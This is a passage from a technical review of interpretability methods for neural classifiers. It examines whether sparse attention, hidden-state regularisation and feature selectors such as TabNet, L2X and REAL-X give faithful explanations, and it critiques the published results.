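Sparsemax brought attention closer to the importance of hidden states in eleven of twelve comparisons. For words, it raised agreement in five comparisons and lowered it in seven, but ten of those twelve changes were smaller than 0.1. In the other two, agreement with gradients rose by 0.20 for the BiLSTM on SST and fell by 0.23 for the Transformer on IMDb. Agreement depends more on the importance measure than on the attention function. For the softmax Transformer on IMDb, agreement with word importance is 0.67 when measured by gradients and 0.20 when measured by leave-one-out.

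Some of the pattern comes from the way Kendall's tau treats ties. Sparsemax produces many ties, because every excluded word has the same weight of zero, whereas the gradient scores of those words generally differ. Meister and colleagues use tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties but can't reach 1 when only one of the two rankings has them. If attention ranks k of n words and ties the rest at zero, the highest possible value is

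√(1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / (n(n − 1)))

even if those k words are the most important ones and stand in the right order. The IMDb reviews average 234 words, by Tutek and Šnajder's count, and a sparsemax classifier in *The Explanation Game* gave weight to about 13 words per review. At those values the limit is 0.33. If the BiLSTM of Meister and colleagues was about as sparse, its 0.31 is near the maximum rather than a sign of poor agreement. (The Transformer's 0.44 lies above the limit, so its attention must have covered more words.) Softmax attention has practically no ties, and its limit is 1.

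The same effect applies to their sparsegen result. On IMDb, agreement between attention and word importance declined as λ increased, so they suggest that sparsity may make attention less faithful. But a larger λ produces more zeros, which lower the limit on agreement regardless of which words keep their weight.

For hidden states, ties have the opposite effect. A BiLSTM hidden state with zero weight gets no gradient under sparsemax, and removing it changes nothing, so both of its importance scores are also zero. Tau-b leaves out pairs that tie in both rankings, so the rise to 0.98 follows almost directly from the definitions and shows little more than that a zero weight removes the hidden state.

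Meister and colleagues also directly measured how much each hidden state mixes information from different words. They took the gradient of the hidden state's length with respect to every word and computed the normalised entropy of the words' shares of the gradient. This entropy is higher when more words influence the hidden state.

| Network | Attention | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
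| BiLSTM | Softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | Softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a review of 234 words, an entropy of 0.71 corresponds to equal influence from about 48 words. In an SST sentence of 17 words, 0.93 corresponds to about 14. This spread of influence is the strongest evidence in the paper against reading attention weights as weights on words, and it applies to both softmax and sparsemax. The entropy fell slightly in five of the six comparisons and rose by 0.01 in the other, which does not support the suggestion in Meister and colleagues' introduction that sparse attention may encourage more mixing.

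### A contradiction over λ

One of the paper's main conclusions does not match its own numbers. Meister and colleagues asked whether sparser attention goes with a sparser set of important words, and correlated λ with the normalised entropy of the words' gradient scores:

| Network | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

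Meister and colleagues state that a larger λ encourages more sparsity. A negative correlation between λ and entropy then means that entropy falls as attention gets sparser, so importance concentrates on fewer words, but they conclude that entropy rises. The version in the conference proceedings has the same definition of λ, the same six numbers and the same conclusion.

Either the printed signs or the sentence must be wrong. If the signs are right, sparser attention went with more concentrated word importance in all six cases, which counts in favour of sparse attention. If they are reversed, the original conclusion stands. Mixing drops slightly under sparsemax, which fits the printed signs, but mixing concerns how words influence hidden states rather than the output. As printed, the numbers do not support the claim that sparse attention spreads importance over more words.

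The correlations don't show that sparse attention isolates a few important words either. A correlation gives the direction of a change but not its size, and Meister and colleagues report that the entropy of word importance stayed quite high in every setting. Their more cautious conclusion still holds despite the discrepancy. In these experiments, concentrating attention on a few positions did not mean that only a few words were influential.

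### Whether the attended words convey the decision

Treviso and Martins had reached a more favourable conclusion in 2020, in *The Explanation Game*, with a test based on communication. A classifier predicts a label for a text. An explainer picks a few words from the text and passes them, without their order, to a "layperson", here a simple linear model. The layperson guesses the classifier's prediction from those words alone. The communication success rate is the percentage of test texts on which the guess matches the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

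The explainers included random choice, gradient-times-input, and attention. Treviso and Martins fixed the number of words each explainer passed on at 5 for SST; 10 for IMDb, AG News (news articles), and Yelp (customer reviews); and 4 for SNLI (sentence-pair inference). They also tried passing on every word with a nonzero weight when using sparse attention.

| Words passed on | Classifier's attention | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
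|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Softmax | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Top gradient-times-input | Softmax | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Top attention | Softmax | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| Top attention | Sparsemax | 85.2 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| All with nonzero attention | Sparsemax | 85.2 | 93.2 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 82.0 |

Sparsemax has a higher success rate than softmax on four of the five datasets, but Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only for explainers of the same classifier. The two classifiers are different models, and the sparsemax one may be easier for a linear model to imitate. Comparisons within one classifier are safer. For the softmax classifier, attention conveyed the decision better than gradients did on every dataset. For the sparsemax classifier, the words with nonzero weight did about as well as a fixed-length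 list, so the number of nonzero weights can set the length of the explanation. On average, 2.6 words had nonzero weight on SST and 24 on Yelp.

On SNLI, the layperson sees the whole second sentence of each pair and correctly guesses about 74 per cent of the model's predictions without any words from the first, so the explanations add only a few points to the score.

In a second experiment, two human annotators took the layperson's role and guessed the labels of 200 IMDb reviews from shuffled words. Their guesses matched the classifier's predictions on 89 per cent of the reviews when they saw five words chosen using either softmax or sparsemax attention, and on 73.5 per cent when the five words were chosen using gradients. On SNLI, the rates were 72 per cent for softmax and 68 per cent for sparsemax. With human readers, attention still had an advantage over gradients, but sparse attention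 had none over softmax.

A list of words can let a reader guess the classifier's decision and still misdescribe what the decision depended on. Suppose a review contains ten favourable words and the classifier depends a little on each. Any one of them lets a reader guess "positive", although deleting it would barely change the classifier's output. The layperson also can't see how the classifier works. It learns which words go with which predictions, so words typical of a label help it predict that label, whatever the classifier's reason for choosing it.

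Treviso and Martins trained an explainer and a linear "layperson" model together to maximise the share of a classifier's predictions that the layperson matched. On SNLI, with fewer than three words per text, the trained layperson matched 93.5 per cent of the predictions, but human readers matched only 58 per cent. The two models had apparently learned associations between words and labels that people could not follow. On IMDb, human readers matched 96.75 per cent with the same method.

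The two papers' findings are therefore compatible. Treviso and Martins use communication success to measure how plausible an explanation is, and attention did well on that measure. Meister and colleagues looked for a small set of words that the output depended on and did not find one. Treviso and Martins also claim that sparse attention produces more faithful explanations by construction. That argument holds for hidden states, but it would hold for words only if each hidden state contained information only about its own word.

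Their results still show that the mixing is limited. Given ten attended words, the linear model recovered 93 per cent of the IMDb predictions, compared with 67 per cent for ten random words. If the mixing had moved information far from the words it came from, the attended words would have been no more informative than random ones.

### Making hidden states differ from one another

If mixed hidden states are the obstacle, one remedy is to change how the network computes them. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) first measured how similar a text's hidden states are, using conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all. Conicity is 1 when all the hidden states point the same way and close to 0 when they point in unrelated directions. Ordinary LSTMs had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with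 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors of the same size.

The weighted sum lies between the hidden states, so if they are nearly the same, any set of weights gives nearly the same sum. This would explain why Jain and Wallace could replace attention weights without changing predictions. The explanation is weaker at the lower end of the range, where a cosine of 0.43 means an angle of about 65 degrees, too wide for the hidden states to be nearly the same.

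Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of separating the states. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state the part that points in the direction of the mean of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual computation and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × conicity

This λ, set to 0.5 for most datasets, is unrelated to sparsegen. On IMDb the penalty lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. Accuracy fell on nine of the fourteen tasks and rose on five. It fell most on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.1 to 58.2 per cent.

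Attention in the new models passed several tests that ordinary LSTMs had failed in 2019. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more, and removing hidden states in order of weight, highest first, changed the prediction sooner on several datasets. But both tests concern hidden states rather than input words, and sparse attention also did well on hidden states. Agreement between attention and the gradients of the input words rose on thirteen of the fourteen tasks. The correlation went from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDb and from 0.19 to 0.58 on detecting paraphrased questions, and fell only on SNLI, from 0.58 to 0.51. Agreement with integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, followed the same pattern. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson correlation because the many words at the bottom of a ranking add noise to Kendall's tau, so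 their figures are not directly comparable with those of Meister and colleagues.

Another of their tests compared attention with rationales, small subsets of words from which the model can still make accurate predictions. The share of attention that fell on the rationale rose on all eight classification datasets, for example from 0.47 to 0.76 on IMDb. The Diversity LSTM's rationales were shorter on five of the datasets but longer on Amazon reviews, anaemia records and tweets. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a 2022 survey, describes them as shorter.

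The new attention weights also looked better. On Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11 per cent of the text, ordinary attention gave it 28.6 per cent of the weight and the Diversity LSTM gave it 3.1 per cent. Human annotators, who judged only plausibility, preferred the new heatmaps on all four datasets they saw, with splits ranging from 62–38 per cent on SNLI to 99–1 on a simple question-answering task.

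The penalty and the subtraction make hidden states differ from one another, but neither requires a state to encode its own word, which leaves a gap in the reasoning behind both LSTMs. If every state encoded only the next word in the text, conicity could still be very low, and attention would consistently mark the wrong position.

### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder addressed that gap directly. They argue that a network trained only to classify whole texts has no reason to keep information about individual words, and they tested four ways of supplying one. The two simplest make the word's input vector part of its hidden state, either by attaching it at the end or by adding it. The third, tying, penalises the squared distance between each hidden state h_t and its word vector e_t:

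penalty = (δ / T) × Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

where T is the number of words and δ sets the strength. The fourth adds a second task, masked language modelling, in which training hides 15 per cent of the words and the network must predict each from the hidden state at its position.

Tutek and Šnajder tested how much the attention weights mattered by replacing them in each trained BiLSTM with equal weights on all words. The table gives the F1 score and how far it dropped. F1 combines missed positives and false positives into one measure, and 100 is the best score.

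| Dataset | Unmodified | Word vector attached | Masked words | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2, −2.8 | 83.7, −1.9 | 82.8, −5.9 | 83.5, −7.0 |
| AG News | 95.9, −2.3 | 95.9, −1.5 | 95.2, −1.5 | 95.0, −3.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9, −9.8 | 91.3, −25.0 | 91.5, −76.3 | 91.4, −39.7 |
| IMDb | 88.3, −10.0 | 88.3, −10.2 | 87.5, −22.8 | 87.1, −56.2 |
| Anaemia | 92.4, −21.6 | 92.8, −19.3 | 89.7, −35.0 | 91.3, −31.4 |

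Tying made the weights matter more on every dataset and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. After tying, the network no longer works without its own attention weights, as the very large drops in F1 show. These drops don't mean that attention has become five times as faithful, because F1 can fall far below what guessing would achieve once a network assigns nearly every text to the same class.

Attaching the word vector made little difference outside 20 Newsgroups, even though it guarantees that the hidden state contains its own word. Adding the vector instead gave comparable F1 results. On IMDb, adding it also raised the mutual information between word vectors and hidden states (an estimate of how well one can be predicted from the other) from 2.5 to 5.0, close to the 5.2 reached by tying. So it isn't enough for a hidden state to contain its own word, because the classifier can still use what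 the state contains about other words.

A further measurement shows what tying changes. The classifier's last step is linear and the attention weights add up to one, so its raw output is a weighted average of the outputs that the individual hidden states would produce alone:

W (Σ_i α_i h_i) + b = Σ_i α_i (W h_i + b)

Tutek and Šnajder converted the output from each hidden state alone into a probability, where 0.5 would mean no preference. In the unmodified BiLSTM on AG News, the average was 0.89, so the hidden state at a typical position was enough for a confident prediction, whichever word was there. With tying, the average fell to 0.62 on AG News, and from 0.63 to 0.53 on IMDb. More of the hidden states at neutral words became neutral too, and the prediction depended on the few that did not.

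Tutek and Šnajder define a faithful attention distribution as one that favours the words a human reader would judge relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility, so the case for Tutek and Šnajder's remedy rests on the measurements, not the definition. They also did not delete words from the input and compare the effect with the attention weights, which would have tested end to end whether attention points to the inputs the model uses. They describe the remedy as an improvement, but not foolproof.

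Both remedies address the part of the problem that sparse attention does not. In the linear model above, sparsemax concentrates α and tying raises s. If attention gives "wonderful" all the weight and s is 0.9, its effective weight is 0.93 and the other words have 0.025 each. With the same s but softmax weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, "wonderful" gets 0.66 and the others 0.12 each. A list of words that is both short and accurate would need both changes, and neither Mohankumar and colleagues nor Tutek and Šnajder combined their remedy with sparse attention. Even with both changes, the excluded words would keep a little influence unless s were exactly 1.

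The problem is harder in deeper networks. Tutek and Šnajder repeated their test with more layers in what they called a preliminary experiment. On IMDb, replacing attention with equal weights lowered the unmodified network's F1 score by 10.0 points with one layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. With tying, the drops were 56.2, 51.2 and 7.6. With the masked-word task, they were erratic, at 22.8, 14.5 and 87.1. Large language models have dozens of layers. Vasylenko and colleagues reported the accuracy of entmax language models in 2025, but accuracy doesn't show whether the models' attention weights identify the words they use, since a model can answer correctly wherever its attention falls.

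## Choosing the input features before the prediction is made

Attention over hidden states comes too late, because by then the network has already mixed information from different words. Selecting features from the raw input avoids the mixing. A selector computes a mask, which has one number per feature, and multiplies each feature's value by its number. Only the products reach the predictor, the network that makes the prediction:

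prediction = predictor(m_1 x_1, m_2 x_2, …, m_n x_n)

If a bank's credit model gives the age column a mask value of 0, the predictor receives 0 whether the applicant is 25 or 70, and no later layer can recover the age. With attention over hidden states, a feature whose own position gets zero weight can still affect the prediction through the other hidden states.

The guarantee requires mask values of exactly zero. A value of 0.001 still lets the applicant's age through, and the next layer can restore it by multiplying by 1,000. The guarantee also covers only the predictor, because the age can still affect which other columns the selector keeps.

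### TabNet's masks for tables

Arık and Pfister (2019), in *TabNet*, applied this idea to tables. Their network builds its prediction over several decision steps, usually between three and ten, and each step has its own mask. Before the first step, the network processes the complete row to get a starting vector. Each step then works as follows:

1. A small layer, h, turns the vector from the previous step into a raw score for every column.
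2. The network multiplies each score by the column's prior, which starts at 1 and depends on how much earlier steps used that column.
3. Sparsemax turns the results into the weights of the mask.
4. The mask multiplies the row's values, and several layers process the products. Half of the output, d, contributes to the prediction, and the other half, a, goes into computing the next mask.

In symbols, for step i:

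M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] · h_i(a[i−1]))

P[i] = (γ − M[1]) · (γ − M[2]) · … · (γ − M[i])

The relaxation parameter γ controls how freely the model can reuse a column in later steps. With γ = 1.3, a column that gets a weight of 0.8 in the first step has a prior of 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5 in the second, while an unused column has a prior of 1.3. The table shows three columns over two steps, assuming their raw scores stay the same.

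| Column | Raw score | Weight, step 1 | Prior for step 2 | Score × prior | Weight, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.02 |

After the second step, column A's prior falls again, to 0.5 × (1.3 − 0.52) = 0.39. Arık and Pfister write that γ = 1 restricts a feature to a single step, which is exactly true only if the feature received all the weight. A weight of 0.8 would leave a prior of 0.2. The discount also raises negative scores instead of lowering them, since multiplying −1 by 0.5 gives −0.5.

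TabNet adds an entropy penalty, averaged over all rows and steps, to the training loss. In the example, the entropy is 0.50 in the first step and 0.78 in the second, so the penalty mostly pushes the second mask to concentrate. The penalty applies to each mask separately, so it doesn't stop different steps from selecting different columns. Five masks with three columns each can therefore add up to an explanation with fifteen columns.

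To combine the masks into one importance score per column, Arık and Pfister weight each step by η[i], the sum of the positive entries in its output d[i]:

importance of column j = Σ_i η[i] M_j[i] / Σ_i η[i]

If η is 1 for the first step and 3 for the second, columns A, B and C score 0.59, 0.395 and 0.015.

A column with zero weight in every step scores exactly zero, and its value did not reach the predictor. Positive scores are a much less certain measure of how much a column matters. Column B can have a lower weight than column A and still matter more if the layers after the mask multiply B by ten times as much. A step with a large η may also have little effect on the prediction, because the final layer can shrink its output or cancel it against another step's.

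Arık and Pfister tested TabNet in 2019 on six synthetic datasets with 10,000 training rows each. In Syn1 to Syn3, the same few columns always determine the label. In Syn4 to Syn6, the value of column X11 determines which other columns matter. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. L2X and INVASE are selectors described below.

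| Dataset | All columns | Relevant columns given | L2X | INVASE | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 0.578 | 0.686 | 0.498 | 0.690 | 0.682 |
| Syn2 | 0.789 | 0.873 | 0.823 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
| Syn3 | 0.854 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.902 | 0.897 |
| Syn4 | 0.558 | 0.774 | 0.678 | 0.787 | 0.776 |
| Syn5 | 0.662 | 0.784 | 0.709 | 0.784 | 0.789 |
| Syn6 | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.877 | 0.878 |

TabNet's AUC scores were about as high as those of a model that received only the relevant columns, so TabNet learned to ignore most of the noise. These scores don't show whether its masks mark the right columns. The evidence for that is a set of pictures in which nearly all the weight falls on relevant columns, including X11 in Syn4. However, Arık and Pfister made the pictures with models trained on 10 million rows, because the masks came out sharper, so the pictures don't show the masks of the models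 that produced the AUC scores.

On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, TabNet gave odour 43 per cent of the total importance, while LIME and two gradient-based methods gave it less than 30 per cent. Arık and Pfister count this in TabNet's favour because odour alone predicts edibility with more than 98.5 per cent accuracy. But that accuracy doesn't measure how much a particular model relies on odour. A model can get the same information from several other columns, and a faithful explanation of that model would give odour less importance.

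Researchers still use the masks as explanations. *Prostate-VarBench* (2025) classifies genetic variants in prostate cancer from 56 features and stores the masks for each case. *One scale to rule them all* (2026) describes a TabNet-based model of cell survival after irradiation as intrinsically interpretable.

### Pushing the masks apart

Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *InterpreTabNet*, found that TabNet's masks were often dense and overlapped. Even with only two steps, the masks together covered every column. Their version samples each mask from a distribution called Gumbel-softmax, explained below, and rewards masks for differing from one another:

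reward = r_M × Σ_{i≠j} KL(M[i] ‖ M[j]), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

For two columns, the KL divergence between the masks (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0. It is 1.76 between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and 4.50 between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). The reward thus grows as the masks concentrate on different columns. It is zero for two sharp masks on the same column, which is a drawback if the task requires comparing income with debt in one step and income with age in another.

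In the 2024 tests, InterpreTabNet was more accurate than TabNet on four of seven datasets, by at most 1.9 percentage points, and less accurate on the other three, by up to 3.3. Accuracy fell as r_M grew. Si and colleagues chose r_M partly by how readable the masks were, requiring, for example, at least two or three important features.

In the InterpreTabNet paper, 20 graduate students also judged which method's figure was best for finding the important features. Thirteen chose InterpreTabNet and three chose TabNet. This measures readability, since the students could not check what the models used. The synthetic datasets are better evidence. InterpreTabNet beat earlier methods on four of the six, and its masks put more weight than TabNet's on the columns that determined the label.

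### Selectors that keep or drop each feature

TabNet's mask weights can take any value between 0 and 1. A hard selector makes a yes-or-no choice for each feature, and training minimises the average of

prediction loss from the kept features + λ × number of features kept

where λ is the price of keeping one feature. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a model on beer reviews. The selector gives every word a probability of being kept and samples a subset, the rationale. A second network predicts the rating from the rationale alone. A further penalty on every switch between kept and dropped words favours unbroken phrases.

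Training by gradient descent needs a slope, and a yes-or-no choice has none. Computing the expected loss exactly would mean trying every possible subset, so Lei and colleagues estimate its gradient from samples. Suppose the selector keeps a word with probability p = 0.5, and the total cost is 0.2 with the word and 0.5 without it. The expected cost is 0.2p + 0.5(1 − p), which has a slope of −0.3, so p should rise. The estimate multiplies the cost of the sampled choice by the slope of that choice's log-probability:

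- word kept: 0.2 × (1 / 0.5) = 0.4
- word dropped: 0.5 × (−1 / 0.5) = −1.0

The average is −0.3, as it should be, but a single sample can be far off and even have the wrong sign.

INVASE reduces this noise by subtracting a baseline from the loss. With a baseline of 0.35, both samples in the example give exactly −0.3. The baseline comes from a third network that receives all the features (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021, *Have We Learned to Explain?*).

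L2X fixes the number of kept features at k and replaces the discrete choice of features with a smooth approximation. It adds random noise to the log-probability of every feature, divides by a temperature, and applies softmax, which gives a sample from the Gumbel-softmax distribution. At a low temperature, one feature gets a weight close to 1 and the others get weights close to 0. L2X draws k such samples and takes each feature's largest weight across them. The noise doesn't depend on the selector's parameters, so ordinary gradients can pass through the softmax. After training, L2X keeps the k most probable features.

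The approximate masks have no exact zeros, so accuracy can fall sharply when a hard selection replaces them. Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2022), in *Bounded logit attention*, trained L2X to tell cats from dogs using 8 of 49 image patches. Its accuracy was 96 per cent with the approximate masks but 50 per cent, no better than guessing, with the hard selection. The predictor had depended on something in the approximate masks that the hard selection removed.

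*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) introduced HardKuma, which can produce exact zeros during training. It draws a number between 0 and 1 from a distribution with adjustable shape, stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, stretching a uniform draw to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 makes about 8 per cent of the values exactly 0 and another 8 per cent exactly 1. The values in between still carry a gradient, which the selector uses to adjust the shape of the distribution.

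Text selectors can drop most of the input with little loss of performance. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, reports that Lei and colleagues' method performed almost as well as a model given the full text, while mostly keeping no more than 30 per cent of it, and that HardKuma improved on their method. In the 2016 tests, when the selector kept 14 per cent of the words to predict a beer's rating for appearance, 96 per cent of the kept words came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. For an attention model that kept 13 per cent of the words, the figure was 81 per cent. Both figures measure localisation, so they show how often the kept words were on topic, but not whether those words determined the rating.

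The results for images, all from 2021 and 2022 or quoted there, vary much more:

| Task for L2X | Input kept | Accuracy, % | Accuracy with the whole image, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 8 of 49 patches | 50.0 | 99.1 |
| Handwritten 3 or 8 | 4 patches | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| Enlarged or normal heart on an X-ray | 10 patches | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| Ten handwritten digits | 1 of 784 pixels | 96.0 | 97.8 |

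Baumhauer and colleagues proposed bounded logit attention as a replacement for L2X. The method scores the cells of a 7 × 7 grid of features that a convolutional network has already computed, caps every score at zero and applies softmax. After training, it keeps only the cells whose capped score is exactly zero, so the number of kept cells can differ between images. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, it reached 82.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.6 for the unmodified network and 77.3 for L2X on the same grid.

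They also tried scoring each cell independently, without softmax. The resulting maps were poorly focused, which they attribute to the lack of competition between features. They did not pursue this variant, so it is only weak evidence that competition is necessary. Each cell summarises a large area of the image, which overlaps with its neighbours' areas. The guarantee therefore applies to cells, and pixels outside a highlighted cell can still affect the prediction, much as neighbouring words can through a hidden state.

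### How the choice of features can give away the label

Jethani and colleagues showed how L2X reached 96 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits from a single pixel, even though one pixel isn't enough to identify a digit. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and then keep a pixel in a different position for each class. The predictor only has to learn which position stands for which digit.

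The simplest case has two classes and two features. If the selector keeps feature 1 for class A and feature 2 for class B, the predictor receives (x₁, 0) or (0, x₂). It can tell the classes apart by checking which entry is zero, even if x₁ and x₂ are random numbers.

Training favours this code because it incurs a smaller penalty. Selecting four relevant features adds 4λ to the loss, while the code adds only λ and also gives perfect predictions. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. They extended the argument to uncertain labels, where different selections can encode different probabilities.

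The guarantee still holds, because the predictor never received the values of the other 783 pixels. But a reader who sees one highlighted pixel will wrongly conclude that the classification depended on its value. The selector made the classification, and the method doesn't explain how. DeYoung and colleagues' description of such models as inherently faithful is therefore true only of the predictor.

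Erasure tests can miss the problem. The kept pixel is sufficient because the predictor uses nothing else, and removing it destroys the code and changes the prediction, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness can both look excellent. Jethani and colleagues point out that training a new predictor on the masked images doesn't help either, because the new predictor can learn the same code.

A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin result to choose a scan, then pass only that scan to the predictor. The predictor infers the troponin result from which scan it receives, even though the explanation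 omits troponin.

TabNet could learn similar codes, because it computes its first mask from the complete row and its later layers can detect which columns are zero. Its Syn4 pictures are evidence against this particular omission, because they show weight on X11, which plays the same role as troponin. Jethani and colleagues tested L2X and INVASE but not TabNet.

### Training the predictor on random selections

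The code works only if the predictor learns which label each selection stands for. To detect such a code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections that keep each feature with probability 0.5. These selections carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X has to learn from the features' values. It then predicts labels from the features that a selector kept, and accuracy much lower than the predictor's suggests a code.

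REAL-X uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from random selections of features, while its selector learns to keep few features that let this predictor identify the right label. BASE-X, the control, uses the same penalty for keeping features and the same kind of gradient estimate but trains the selector and predictor together. The table gives the 2021 results on handwritten digits, where a model given the whole image scored 97.8 per cent.

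| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor, % | Accuracy with EVAL-X, % |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's score fell almost to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. BASE-X's fell by 36 points and REAL-X's by 7, so most of the improvement comes from training the predictor separately. On chest X-rays, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X all scored between 51 and 54 per cent with EVAL-X, when guessing would score about 50.

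Large gaps between EVAL-X scores are more reliable than the exact scores. A random selection from 784 pixels keeps 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so EVAL-X is almost never trained on a selection of a few dozen pixels. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against separate models trained on each subset of features and got similar results, but this check is feasible only when there are few features. REAL-X also has an advantage under EVAL-X because its predictor is trained the same way.

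Two other tests do not use the evaluator. In the first, on synthetic data like Syn4, REAL-X always selected X11, while the other selectors did so 24 to 62 per cent of the time. But REAL-X also kept more irrelevant features than INVASE. They made up as much as 11 per cent of its selection, compared with at most 3 per cent of INVASE's. In the second, two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29. The radiologists judged what a doctor would need, which may differ from what the model used.

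Training the predictor on random selections prevents arbitrary codes, but the selector can still do part of the classification. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "wonderful", and other words determine whether the review is positive or negative. A predictor trained on random selections gives "wonderful" alone a 0.9 probability of being positive and "dull" alone a 0.9 probability of being negative. The selector can read the whole review and keep only the word that matches its overall sentiment. The prediction loss is then −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If adding two more words would reduce that loss to zero but the penalty for each word is more than 0.053, selecting the single word gives a lower total loss. EVAL-X would also give this selection a good score, even though it omits the words that determined the review's sentiment.

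### Selectors that settle early on a poor subset

Joint training has another weakness, which researchers call interlocking. An untrained selector picks features more or less at random, and the predictor adapts to them. The selector then has an incentive to keep supplying what the predictor can already use. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) cites a 2021 study of this problem in text models. Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024), in *Comprehensive Attribution*, measured it on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs of nine kinds of object, by comparing the prediction loss for different combinations:

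| Predictor trained on | Loss when it receives the object | Loss when it receives the background |
|---|---|---|
| The object | 0.0027 | 0.0320 |
| The background | 0.0298 | 0.0080 |

The loss is lowest when the selector picks the object and the predictor is trained on it. But if both networks start with the background, switching only the selector to the object raises the loss from 0.0080 to 0.0298, and switching only the predictor raises it to 0.0320. Training can therefore stay on the background.

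Zhang and colleagues treat the background as noise, which is hard to reconcile with their results. The loss of a predictor trained on backgrounds is only about a quarter of the loss for the mismatched pairs. Real backgrounds often appear with certain objects, and cutting an object out leaves its silhouette, which can also reveal the label.

Their remedy, COMET, adds a detector trained on complete images and then frozen. The selector minimises

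loss from the kept pixels − a × detector's loss on the dropped pixels + b × max(share kept − t, 0)

The middle term penalises the selector whenever the detector can still recognise the object in the dropped pixels. This pushes the selection away from the background even after the predictor has adapted, and favours keeping the whole object over keeping just enough for a prediction. The last term limits the selection to roughly a fraction t of the image. Zhang and colleagues set t to 10 per cent.

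In 2024 tests on ImageNet-9, COMET was right 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.2 for an ordinary network given the whole image and 66.1 for REAL-X. The researchers attribute REAL-X's low score to the difference between the random selections its predictor trains on and the selections it later receives. Training the predictor separately can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on photographs, although accuracy on handwritten digits fell by only about four points.

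COMET again trains its selector and predictor together, so the predictor can still learn to read the label from the shape of the selection. The detector only discourages encoding the label in a single pixel, because most of the object would then remain in the dropped pixels. The masks also have continuous values, so pixels with low weights are not fully hidden.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that COMET beats the ordinary network because it removes distracting background. The selector may also pass its own classification to the predictor through its choice of pixels. Their erasure test can't distinguish these explanations. Removing the top 20 per cent of pixels lowered COMET's accuracy to 2.1 per cent, well below the 11 per cent expected from guessing among nine classes. The altered images therefore pushed the predictor towards wrong answers, which could happen whether the erasure removed evidence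 or corrupted the selector's signal. An evaluator trained on random selections could help separate the two, but their main experiments do not include one.

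## Training losses that concentrate the saliency map

Selectors make features compete by withholding some of them from the predictor. A less drastic method passes every feature to the network and adds a penalty on its saliency map to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty(saliency map)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. When two networks are equally accurate, training favours the one with the more concentrated map because its loss is lower. But the network still receives every feature, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a feature has little influence.

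### Penalties on input gradients

If the map is a gradient, it is computed by differentiating the output with respect to the input. Training with a penalty on the map requires a second derivative, because the penalty must be differentiated with respect to the network's weights. For example, the model f = wx² has a gradient score of 2wx, which is 3 when w = 0.5 and x = 3. If the penalty is the square of the score, its derivative with respect to w is 2 × 3 × 2x = 36, where the factor 2x is the second derivative of f, taken once with respect to x and once with respect to w. Training software computes such derivatives by backpropagating through the first backward pass.

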